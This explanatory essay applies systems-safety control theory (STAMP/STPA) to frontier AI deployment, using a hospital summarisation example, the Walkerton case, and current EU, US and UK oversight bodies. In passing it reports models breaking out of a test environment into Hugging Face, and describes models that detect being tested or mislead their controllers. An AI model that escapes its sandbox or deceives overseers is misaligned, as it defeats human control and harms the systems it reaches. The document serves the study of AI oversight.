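# Frontier AI deployment as a layered sociotechnical control structure

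## What does it mean to treat safety as a control problem?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them and many more organisations build on them, so several parties share responsibility for what a model does. The developer trains the model and decides whether and when to release it. A deployer puts the model into a product or service. Users work with that product, which can also affect people who never use it. Regulators write and enforce rules for some or all of these parties. If a hospital uses a developer's model to summarise patients' records, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor who reads the summary is the user, and the patient is an affected person who may not know that a model was involved. A developer that uses its own models for its own work (internal deployment) is both developer and deployer.

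Engineers call such a combination of technology, people, organisations and rules a sociotechnical system. Chemical plants, railways and airlines are sociotechnical systems too, and people have worked on their safety for much longer. One school of safety engineering treats safety as a control problem, in which somebody or something has to keep a dangerous process within limits and find out in time when it is leaving them. "Control" is used here in the engineering sense, which covers the work of a ministry as well as that of a thermostat.

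### One loop, four conditions

In *Engineering a Safer World*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) uses a batch chemical reactor as an example. Adding catalyst starts a reaction that produces heat, and water flowing through a condenser removes the heat. The temperature must stay below a set limit. A computer opens and closes the catalyst and water valves. In control theory, the computer is the controller, the reactor is the controlled process, and each command to a valve is a control action. Sensors close the loop by sending measurements back to the computer as feedback.

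A controller can do its job only under four conditions, which go back to the cybernetics of the 1950s:

- *Goal.* The controller needs something to maintain. Here it is a temperature below the limit.
- *Action.* The controller must be able to change the state of the process. The valves have to work, and the water has to carry off enough heat.
- *Model.* The controller needs a picture of the process: its present state, how its variables depend on one another, and how it can change. A thermostat gets by with a couple of numbers, while air traffic control needs an enormous model. Engineers call this picture the process model, or the mental model when the controller is a person.
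- *Observability.* Information has to come back from the process, or the model goes out of date.

A design can meet the observability condition on paper but not in practice. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, the control panel showed operators that a valve had moved when it had not, because the indicator tracked the electrical signal to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Delays can also make a correct command arrive too late, since a valve takes time to respond, the reaction takes time to cool, and a sensor may take readings only at intervals.

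### Losses in which every part works

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its parts worked as specified. When the craft unfolded its landing legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown. The software controlling the descent therefore had a process model in which the craft had already landed, and it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

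The batch reactor had an accident of the same type. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) heads its diagram of the reactor "Accident with No Component Failures". More reliable valves or software would not have prevented the accident, because each was already doing what it was supposed to do. A mechanical interlock that stops the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve is shut might have prevented it. Leveson concludes that safety, unlike reliability, is a property of the whole system and not of a single component. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks, but cannot say whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it.

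Older methods mostly look for failures. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a burst vessel, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, often with a probability attached to each. The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model pictures an organisation's defences as slices with holes in them, and a loss occurs when the holes line up. Leveson (2004), who sets out the rival control account, grants that models built on chains of events work well when physical components break, and Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, keeps component failure as one cause among several. But a fault tree made of component failures has no branch for the loss of the lander. The slices in Reason's model protect well only if their holes are largely independent. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had many layers of defence, but poor maintenance,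 flawed design and economic pressure had weakened them before the disaster there, and the plant had even turned off its refrigeration. The control view requires analysts to examine how such defences are managed. Reason also traced holes back to managers' decisions, so the difference is partly one of emphasis.

### From the legislature to the working floor

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) presents a single diagram that includes the people who write a reactor's operating procedure, those who set the budget for maintaining its valves, and the law that defines the plant's obligations to its neighbours. Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark had started with control systems for hazardous plants. After examining accident records, the researchers turned to studying the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then management, and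 finally legislation.

The diagram is a stack with government at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work on the hazardous process. Laws, regulations, company policy and plans pass down the stack, and each level adds detail that the level above could not know. Work logs, operations reviews, incident reports and accident analyses pass up. Every middle level is therefore both a controller of the level below and a controlled process for the level above.

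Rasmussen worried that the levels change at different speeds. Technology on the working floor was changing faster than management, and legislation lagged further still. In the United States, detailed rules typically took six to ten years to write, and regulators came to rely more on a general duty, under which an employer must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards but works out for itself how to do so. This leaves detailed decisions to the people with the relevant knowledge, but it also makes the regulator dependent on what the company documents and discloses. Rasmussen warned, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He also worried that people at every level make reasonable local savings which together move the organisation toward an accident, and this became an influential account of drift.

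Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), builds on this hierarchy. Its basic unit is the safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to prevent losses. A loss occurs when the control structure, meaning all the controllers and the channels between them, fails to enforce a constraint. Analysts state constraints for the whole system first and then break them down. The reactor's temperature, for example, must stay below its limit. The designers choose a condenser to achieve that, so water must flow whenever catalyst goes in. A computer controls the valves, so its software must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Somebody has to check that the software does this, and a manager has to give that person the time and authority to check.

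STAMP uses two hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Both run from the legislature through regulators, courts, insurers and company management. The development hierarchy ends with designers and manufacturers, and the operating hierarchy ends with operators and the physical process. The two hierarchies also have to exchange information. For example, an aircraft manufacturer tells airlines which operating conditions its safety analysis assumed, and airlines report how the aircraft behaves in service. In frontier AI, the developer belongs mostly to the development hierarchy and the deployer to the operating hierarchy. They are often separate companies, so the exchange depends on contracts and goodwill as much as on engineering.

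Safety can be controlled without a strong state or a rigid chain of command. Leveson asks only that responsibility for safety sit somewhere suitable, and prefers that company management carry it, with government stepping in where companies cannot or will not. Supervisors can set objectives instead of giving instructions, but they then need good feedback. The official reports on the loss of a Milstar satellite and of two Mars missions all criticised how managers had moved from close oversight to a lighter style they called "insight".

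The approach has supporters in transport. According to a publication list kept by MIT, specialists from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency and NASA reported in 2024 on a joint evaluation of STPA, the forward-looking hazard analysis based on STAMP.

### Walkerton, May 2000

Heavy rain between 8 and 12 May 2000 washed bacteria from farm manure into Well 5, a shallow municipal well in Walkerton, Ontario, Canada, a town of 4,800 people. The water utility treated its water with chlorine, and the amount left after treatment is a quick indication of whether the dose is high enough. The foreman visited the well between 13 and 15 May but did not measure the remaining chlorine. On 17 May, a private laboratory told the utility's general manager that samples from 15 May contained *E. coli*. Residents began to fall ill the next day.

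The regional public health unit asked the manager about the water on 19 and 20 May. He said it was fine and withheld the laboratory results, partly to hide that he had run another well without chlorination and partly because he did not understand that *E. coli* could kill. The health unit passed his assurances on to the public. It advised people to boil their water on 21 May, before it had results from its own samples, but only about half the residents heard about it that day. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill.

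*A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, 2003) traces the accident upward through the control structure. At each level, a controller lacked information it needed, had false information, or didn't use the information it had.

| Level | Feedback it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The well | Continuous readings of chlorine and cloudiness | Provincial guidelines had called for monitors on wells of this type since 1994, but nobody reviewed existing wells |
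| Operators | Daily chlorine measurements | They skipped most of them and entered invented figures |
| The utility's elected commissioners | An independent view of water treatment | They watched the finances, and accepted the manager's word that he would correct faults found in a 1998 inspection |
| Regional health unit | Every adverse test result | No results came, and the unit took the silence as good news |
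| Ministry of the Environment | Evidence that the utility had corrected its faults | It made no follow-up inspection after 1998, and answered five laboratory warnings in early 2000 with phone calls |
| Ministry of Health | Assurance that bad results reached its local units | Its minister asked in 1997 for a legal duty to report them, and the environment minister declined |
| Provincial government | The effects of its own cuts and reforms | It set up no means of measuring them |

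The laboratory results are the most instructive case. Until 1996, government laboratories tested the water and shared what they found with the relevant agencies as well as the utility. A guideline was enough to ensure this. Then the province closed its laboratories and private ones took over the testing. The health unit asked whether it would still receive adverse results, and the environment ministry's local office assured it in writing that it would. But nobody had a mechanism for informing the private laboratories of the guideline. The one that Walkerton hired in May 2000 had never heard of it and considered test results confidential to the client, who was the utility's manager. An employee of the utility bypassed him with an anonymous call to the ministry's emergency line on 20 May, three days after the laboratory's warning.

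The problem at the provincial level was different. The province had cut the environment ministry's budget by 42% and laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored and enforced environmental rules. In January 2000, the ministry's own water policy staff warned in a report that, since privatisation, no mechanism ensured that the authorities would hear about contaminated water. The government ignored the report. More reporting would hardly have helped, because the government had received the feedback and had not changed its priorities or its view of the system.

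The manager lied, and he could have acted days earlier, but his lie could delay a public health response only because so much of the information ran through him. Government representatives argued at the public inquiry that he or the utility was solely responsible, and Leveson and colleagues say that one or two people in every audience raise the same objection. It is fairer to doubt how much STAMP itself added, because the analysis rests largely on the inquiry's findings, and the inquiry had already rejected the government's argument and recommended enforceable rules, compulsory training and money for the ministry. At Walkerton, the method contributes a routine for asking the same questions about every level. It is also much easier to see which missing report mattered once people have died.

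### How the approach reached AI

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*, applied seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book to AI. Dobbe objected that work called "AI safety" had concentrated on the model, its objective and its data. Predictive policing shows why this focus is too narrow. Even if engineers correct for bias in a model's outputs, police officers can still use those outputs to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. The new arrest records then become training data. Tests of the model alone would miss this loop because part of it runs through the police force.

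Dobbe applies the four conditions most fully to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on an automated risk classification. The system influenced decisions about families (action) using inputs it should not have had (observability). It did not represent how a false accusation affects a household (model), and it had no safeguard against one (goal). The conditions fit the case unevenly, since using illegitimate inputs is more a legal wrong than a gap in observation. The point about the missing model is stronger, because families went into debt and lost their homes, and on Dobbe's account the system had no way of registering such harm.

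Dobbe did not expect the transfer to AI to be easy. A reactor has a temperature limit and two valves, but AI systems are so flexible that it is hard even to write down what they must never do. In January 2022, before large language models (the technology behind chatbots) came into mass use, Dobbe singled them out as a case where developers struggled to impose reasonable safety requirements at all. Dobbe also cautioned that whoever designs a control structure decides who has power over whom, so the people a system could harm should take part in its design.

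## How is frontier AI deployment drawn and analysed as a control structure?

Dobbe warned that it is hard to write down what a flexible AI system must never do. STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, begins with that task. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
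3. Identify control actions that would create a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause those actions, or keep a sound action from taking effect.

To see how the steps apply to frontier AI, suppose that a developer has released a model that hospitals use to summarise patients' records. After an update, the model begins to leave drug allergies out of some summaries. The developer's release team can restrict the model, for example by moving hospitals back to the previous version, or withdraw it from all customers. Analysts would ideally work through such a case before the release, while contracts and software are still easy to change.

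### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as patients dying or being injured, hospitals falling behind with treatment, or the developer losing revenue and its reputation. An analyst who lists only the developer's losses will see withdrawal mainly as a source of loss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to internal deployment from the developer's viewpoint. Its six losses include loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code. It leaves harm to society to a higher-level analysis.

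A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts choose states that people inside the system can do something about. The operators of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. In the same way, neither the hospital nor the developer can control which patients have allergies. The hospital case has two main hazards:

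- *Incomplete summaries.* Clinicians treat patients using summaries that lack essential information.
- *Lost service.* Hospitals lose the summaries while they have no working substitute.

Neither hazard refers to a faulty component, because that would narrow the search for causes too early. Incomplete summaries count as a hazard even if most doctors also check the full record, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which a busy doctor doesn't check it.

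Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. Clinicians must have all the information they need for safe treatment, and hospitals must always have a working substitute for the model. A further constraint is that if incomplete summaries do reach clinicians, someone must detect and stop the summaries before they harm a patient.

Constraints for frontier AI can be much harder to check than a reactor's temperature limit. Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards, one of which is a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its actual capabilities or autonomy. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must always be at least as strong as those capabilities require. A developer can comply only if it can measure what the model can do.

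### Who controls whom

In the second step, analysts draw the controllers and the channels between them. The table shows a generic structure for a released model, with one control action and one feedback channel for each link. Real structures have many more of both and differ between countries.

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts | Regulator | Laws that set its powers, and rulings on how it uses them | Annual reports and court filings |
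| Regulator | Developer's board and executives | Orders to correct a breach | Incident reports |
| Board and executives | Release and safety teams | Criteria for releasing and withdrawing models | Test results and risk reports |
| Release and safety teams | Deployer | Limits on access to the model | Reports of faults |
| Deployer | User | Rules on which tasks the model may be used for | Complaints and corrections |
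| User | Model in use | Requests, and decisions to accept or reject an answer | The model's answers |

The entries describe channels that should exist, whether or not anyone uses them well. Leveson and Thomas stress that a control structure does not imply obedience, and that part of the analyst's job is to find out what happens when people ignore an instruction or a report never arrives.

They also distinguish control from influence. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not control it. Similarly, a hospital that threatens to cancel its contract may push the developer to act, but the developer still decides what happens to the model.

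The link between the release team and the deployer matters most in the hospital case, because the developer and the hospital each have only part of what a controller needs. Hospital staff can find a missing allergy by comparing the summary with the full record, which the developer may have no right to see. Only the developer can repair or replace the model.

Links can also skip layers. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change or stop it directly, whatever the hospital does. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

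Drawing the structure also shows what feedback is missing. Leveson and Thomas start from the controllers' responsibilities, work out what information each one needs to carry them out, and then choose the measurements. An aircraft's automatic brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must detect skids, which requires the speed of the wheels. The release team has to restrict a model that endangers patients without leaving hospitals with no alternative. It needs to know whether the summaries are complete, whether each hospital has a substitute, and which version of the model each hospital is running. A monitoring system that counts crashes and slow responses would provide none of this information.

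Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation draws a much simpler diagram in *Engineering a Safer World: Risk Modelling* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's book and based on a conference talk. An AI agent and its user are at the bottom of the diagram. A research and development process produces the agent, and a deployment and monitoring system controls it in use. Company leadership oversees both, and "society" (regulators, courts, insurers and public associations) oversees the companies.

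Sourbut's diagram keeps development and operation side by side, as Leveson's two hierarchies do, so it includes the researchers who would have to repair the model. The table omits them, but it separates the developer from the deployer and the legislature from the regulator. Sourbut mentions that more than one company may be involved but does not draw them separately. Separating developer and deployer is worth the extra rows for a withdrawal decision, because the fault shows up in one company and only the other can correct it.

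Sourbut also suggests checking whether each controller can sense, understand, decide and act, a list that closely follows the four conditions for control. For instance, a deployer senses mainly through its logs. A regulator might receive good information but lack the staff to understand it.

### Four ways to get a withdrawal wrong

In the third step, analysts look for circumstances in which each control action would create a hazard. The action may be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or applied for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, though each type has variants. For example, a restriction can be too weak if the release team blocks the model in the developer's own chat product but leaves it available to hospitals' software.

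Each unsafe control action becomes a requirement when the analyst turns it round:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The release team does not restrict the model while it is leaving allergies out of summaries | Incomplete summaries | The team must restrict the model whenever summaries lack essential information |
| Harmful when given | The team withdraws the model while hospitals have no working substitute | Lost service | The team must not withdraw the model until hospitals have a substitute |
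| Badly timed | The team restricts the model only after clinicians have relied on the summaries long enough to harm a patient | Incomplete summaries | The team must complete the restriction within a set number of hours |
| Wrong duration | The team lifts the restriction before anyone has confirmed the repair | Incomplete summaries | The team must keep the restriction until tests on clinical records confirm the repair |

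Each entry describes the real situation and leaves out what the team believes about it. An entry such as "The team leaves the model in place because it thinks the reports are mistaken" would mix an unsafe action with its cause, and analysts look for causes in the next step.

Two of these requirements can conflict. If the summaries omit allergies and a hospital has no substitute, the team must restrict the model but must not withdraw it. No rule for the release team can resolve this conflict when it occurs, so the developer and the hospital have to prepare before the hospital starts using the model, by keeping a tested substitute, such as the previous version, or enough staff to read the original records. The analysis of one team's decision therefore leads to requirements for a contract and for another organisation's staffing.

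### Two loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how a hazard comes about. Either a controller gives an unsafe control action, and the analyst has to explain why, or it gives the right instruction and the system does not carry it out. The hospital case includes an example of each.

*The release team never learns of the fault.* Doctors notice missing allergies and tell the hospital's IT desk, which treats each report as a local error and corrects the summary by hand. The developer's monitoring tracks crashes and response times, which stay normal, so the team believes the update is working and leaves it in place.

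To prevent this, the contract must require the hospital to report missing clinical information to a named person at the developer. After every update, hospital staff must also compare a sample of summaries with the full records, including summaries that nobody has complained about. A release team that waits for complaints would be treating silence as good news, as the health unit did at Walkerton.

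*The restriction does not reach every hospital.* The release team orders a return to the previous version. This changes the default, but some hospitals' software requests the updated version by name and keeps receiving it. The developer's dashboard shows only that the team issued the order, not whether every hospital has switched, and the team moves on. Similarly, the valve indicator at Three Mile Island showed that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed.

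The developer must therefore block the faulty version itself and keep a record of which deployers use which version. The team must treat a restriction as complete only when data from the deployers' systems confirm it. A regular drill would test the arrangement before anyone depends on it.

The handbook lists many possible causes to consider but doesn't set a fixed form for scenarios. Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal procedure, in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers find gaps.

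### Acting before the harm occurs

A restriction protects patients only if it arrives in time:

**detection time + decision time + action time < time until harm**

The delay starts when the model begins to omit allergies, which may be well before the first report. Suppose the developer needs 6 hours to detect the problem, 20 hours to decide on a restriction, and 4 hours to carry it out at every hospital. The decision takes 20 hours because a committee of executives has to approve it and meets once a day. If the first serious harm occurs after 24 hours, the restriction, which takes 30 hours in total, comes 6 hours too late, even though everyone has followed the procedure.

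The next table shows what different changes would achieve. All the numbers are invented, and harm occurs after 24 hours in every row.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Action | Total hours | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 6 | 20 | 4 | 30 | No |
| Instant detection | 0 | 20 | 4 | 24 | No |
| Instant action | 6 | 20 | 0 | 26 | No |
| On-call manager decides | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
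| On-call manager decides, at a weekend | 20 | 2 | 4 | 26 | No |

Even perfect monitoring would not get the restriction in place on time here, because waiting for the committee to decide takes up most of the available time. Letting an on-call manager decide solves the problem on weekdays. At weekends, when fewer hospital staff are there to notice and report omissions, the restriction would still be two hours late, which an average response time would not show.

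A manager with two hours to decide will have less evidence than the committee and will sometimes restrict a sound model, which can itself create a hazard. The manager's delegated power is therefore better suited to narrow, easily reversed restrictions than to full withdrawal.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. A company with a working off switch could therefore still have lost control if it couldn't use the switch in time. They combined STPA with STECA, which looks for gaps in written plans for governing a system, and FRAM, which traces how ordinary variations in work combine. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid control actions ineffective.

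The upper layers, such as legislatures and regulators, cannot respond within hours. Rasmussen was already worried about the lag in regulation, and Sourbut considers it especially harmful in a field that moves as fast as AI. They can still help in advance by requiring developers to decide who may restrict a model and how quickly that person must be told of a fault.

### PHASE: adapting the steps to AI

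Several researchers have tried STPA on AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) keeps the standard four steps and counts AI agents as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and computer programs. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) provides a guideline for adapting each step, called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

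PHASE was developed from three case studies. In the Netherlands, a team was designing a statistical model to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. In Canada, researchers were developing an algorithm that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each patient. The third case was about text-to-image tools that artists use to make storyboards. The lead author consulted the developers of the two medical systems, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the storyboarding case.

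PHASE widens the range of losses analysts consider beyond injury and death to include poor performance, such as wasted time or damaged reputations, and what the guideline calls sociotechnical harm. In the storyboarding case, sociotechnical harm included losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility. For the hospital summaries, it would include loss of patients' privacy.

PHASE also draws the system boundary around the processes of developing and using a model. Developers choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns from them. A boundary around the model alone would therefore leave out most of the points where people can intervene. Rismani and colleagues used three boundaries for each case, covering stages such as data collection, model development and use, and drew nine control diagrams in all.

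In these diagrams, a component's role can change with its setting. A sepsis alert is advice if the doctor is free to ignore it, but it effectively controls the doctor if the hospital requires doctors to act on it. The same could happen with the summaries. The layer table shows the user controlling the model, but if hospital policy requires doctors to work only from the summary, the model largely determines what they know about the patient.

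The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. But Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social setting than on technical timing. For example, a product deadline might leave developers too little time to deal with a safety requirement.

PHASE adds loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what an AI system can do faster than the safeguards change. Rismani and colleagues call this class unique to AI. It fits the hospital case well, since an update caused the omissions. But the general problem is older, and the 2018 handbook already tells analysts to look for decision rules that become inadequate as a system changes. AI differs in how often the changes come and how hard they are to predict.

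The sepsis case shows why the wider view is useful. An audit of the alert alone could find acceptable accuracy, but a doctor who misreads the alert or trusts it too much could still make the wrong diagnosis. Experts checked the hazards from the case studies, and the team tried the guideline out with graduate students. This is good evidence that people can apply the steps to AI systems, but much weaker evidence that PHASE would help a frontier developer prevent harm, because the team did not measure this and none of the three systems was an AI agent. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the language of control and feedback describes collaboration poorly.

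### What can go wrong in each part of the loop

Analysts can only guard against the causes they think of, so *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of AI-specific causes to use as prompts. The table covers a loop in which people control a system that contains AI. Some of these causes appear below, with invented examples from the hospital case.

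| Part of the loop | Cause of lost control | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's decisions | People depend on the system and are unwilling to take it offline | The developer fears losing customers, and hospitals have cut the staff who read full records |
| Controller's process model | The AI behaves differently in use from how it behaved in tests | The release team relies on tests that contained few patients with allergies |
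| Controlled process | The AI gives its goals a different priority from the one its designers intended | Summaries stay short at the expense of completeness, despite an instruction to list every allergy |
| Actuators, which carry out commands | A command goes missing, arrives late or runs into an authentication problem | Some hospitals' software goes on using the faulty version |
| Sensors, which return feedback | Feedback is wrong or missing, and the AI's workings are hard to inspect | The summaries read well, and the gap shows only beside the full record |
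| Delays | The AI works much faster than the people controlling it | Thousands of summaries reach clinicians before the committee meets |

Dependence is a particularly difficult cause to address, because better information does not remove it. The release team may know that the model is dangerous and have the power to restrict it, but still not do so. Barrett and colleagues describe several reasons: a company may need the revenue, an essential service may be unable to run without the system, investors may resist limits, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit a problem. The developer can reduce the pressure by setting its withdrawal criteria before release. Hospitals can reduce it by keeping a substitute for the model, which also makes withdrawal less harmful.

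When AI works faster than people can respond, its controllers have to predict problems, and Barrett and colleagues expect them to do this poorly for complex AI systems. If harm could follow within minutes, an on-call manager would be too slow, so the developer would need limits already in place or an automatic stop.

Barrett and colleagues tested their table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in private chats. The unsafe control actions resemble those in the hospital case. The agency's staff may leave an inadequate agent in operation, update it unnecessarily, act too late, or put it back into use, mistakenly believing it is safe. They might otherwise discover a missed threat only when a bomb went off, so they check samples of both flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's results with threats they hear about from other sources.

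Some causes in the table, such as dependence and slow decisions, can also delay the recall of a car or a drug. The causes more specific to AI concern the process model and the controlled process, where an AI system may behave differently in tests and in use, or even mislead its controllers. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and limit it to a single loop during operation. They leave out managers and regulators, except as the source of the limits that the controller is supposed to enforce. In the hospital case, the table would help the release team find out why it had not restricted the model, but it would not cover a regulator that never heard about the omissions.

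## Which control loops connect governments and outside assessors to AI developers?

A regulator cannot order a developer to act if no one tells it that a model is leaving out allergies. Governments have only recently begun to require such reports from frontier developers, and the reports go to bodies with very different powers. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. California and New York have passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute test models, but only if developers agree.

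The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Law or body | What it can order | What it receives | How quickly | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, corrections, withdrawal from the EU market, fines | Notice of advanced models, risk reports, incident reports | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | Require its approval before each release |
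| California's SB 53 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | Safety frameworks, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Order a developer to withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Order a developer to withdraw a model |
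| CAISI | Nothing | Early access to some developers' models | Before release | Demand access or delay a release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Models and information that developers choose to share | Often before release | Demand access or delay a release |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing such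 a model.

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement.

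Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (law firm WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), and restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). No other public body in the table has comparable power over a model.

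The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request is an early step, and the Office may then need to evaluate the model and hear the developer's side before it orders anything. This loop can correct a developer's weak risk assessments, but it is far too slow to respond to a faulty update that could injure a patient within 24 hours.

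The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Office has since opened channels that bypass the developer's management, including a confidential one for whistleblowers and one for companies that build on a model. A scientific panel can also send it "qualified alerts" about systemic risks (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But staff still have to follow up the alerts, and the evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

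The Act is also weak on internal deployment. Its duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before the Office has a clear right to inspect it.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it leaves the content mostly to them. This resembles the general duty that Rasmussen described, in which the regulator depends on what the company documents. Developers send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. Neither of them can order a developer to restrict a model, so even a prompt report leads to no direct control action from the state.

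The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model's intrusion into another company's computers may therefore fall outside the definition if nobody is hurt, even though a regulator would want this kind of early warning.

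The deadlines in both states also don't limit how long a developer may take to discover an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when it determines that one has occurred. A developer that takes three months to notice a problem and two weeks to report it has still met California's deadline.

At the federal level, CAISI relies on agreements with developers for early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Government testers can find a dangerous capability before the model is released to the public, but the developer decides what to do about it.

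President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems, and Trump said he might create a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is fair because the accord has no penalties, although journalists and investors can check whether the companies keep their public promises.

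The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body within a government department, not a regulator. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for cyber, biological and chemical risks and tried to get past the model's safeguards (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Its influence comes from its expertise and from developers' wish to keep working with it.

### What outside assessors can see

For years, developers mostly gave outside assessors a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's entry on GPT-5, the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. Some assessors could test the model with its safety filters off, which helps measure what it can do. But assessors learn little from this testing about what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether anyone was monitoring them.

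*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some models also detect that they are being tested, which makes late tests even less reliable. Apollo wants assessors to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in such work, but its argument about timing still holds.

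In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside assessors inside the leading companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to give them employee-level access as well. More than 100 researchers and other experts then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asked for five things:

- Assessors should have full editorial control, and no payment should depend on their findings.
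- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise.
- Assessors should be open about their methods and terms, and able to speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not be able to punish them for unflattering conclusions, for example through lawsuits or loss of funding.
- Their access should match that of the company's own senior risk assessors.

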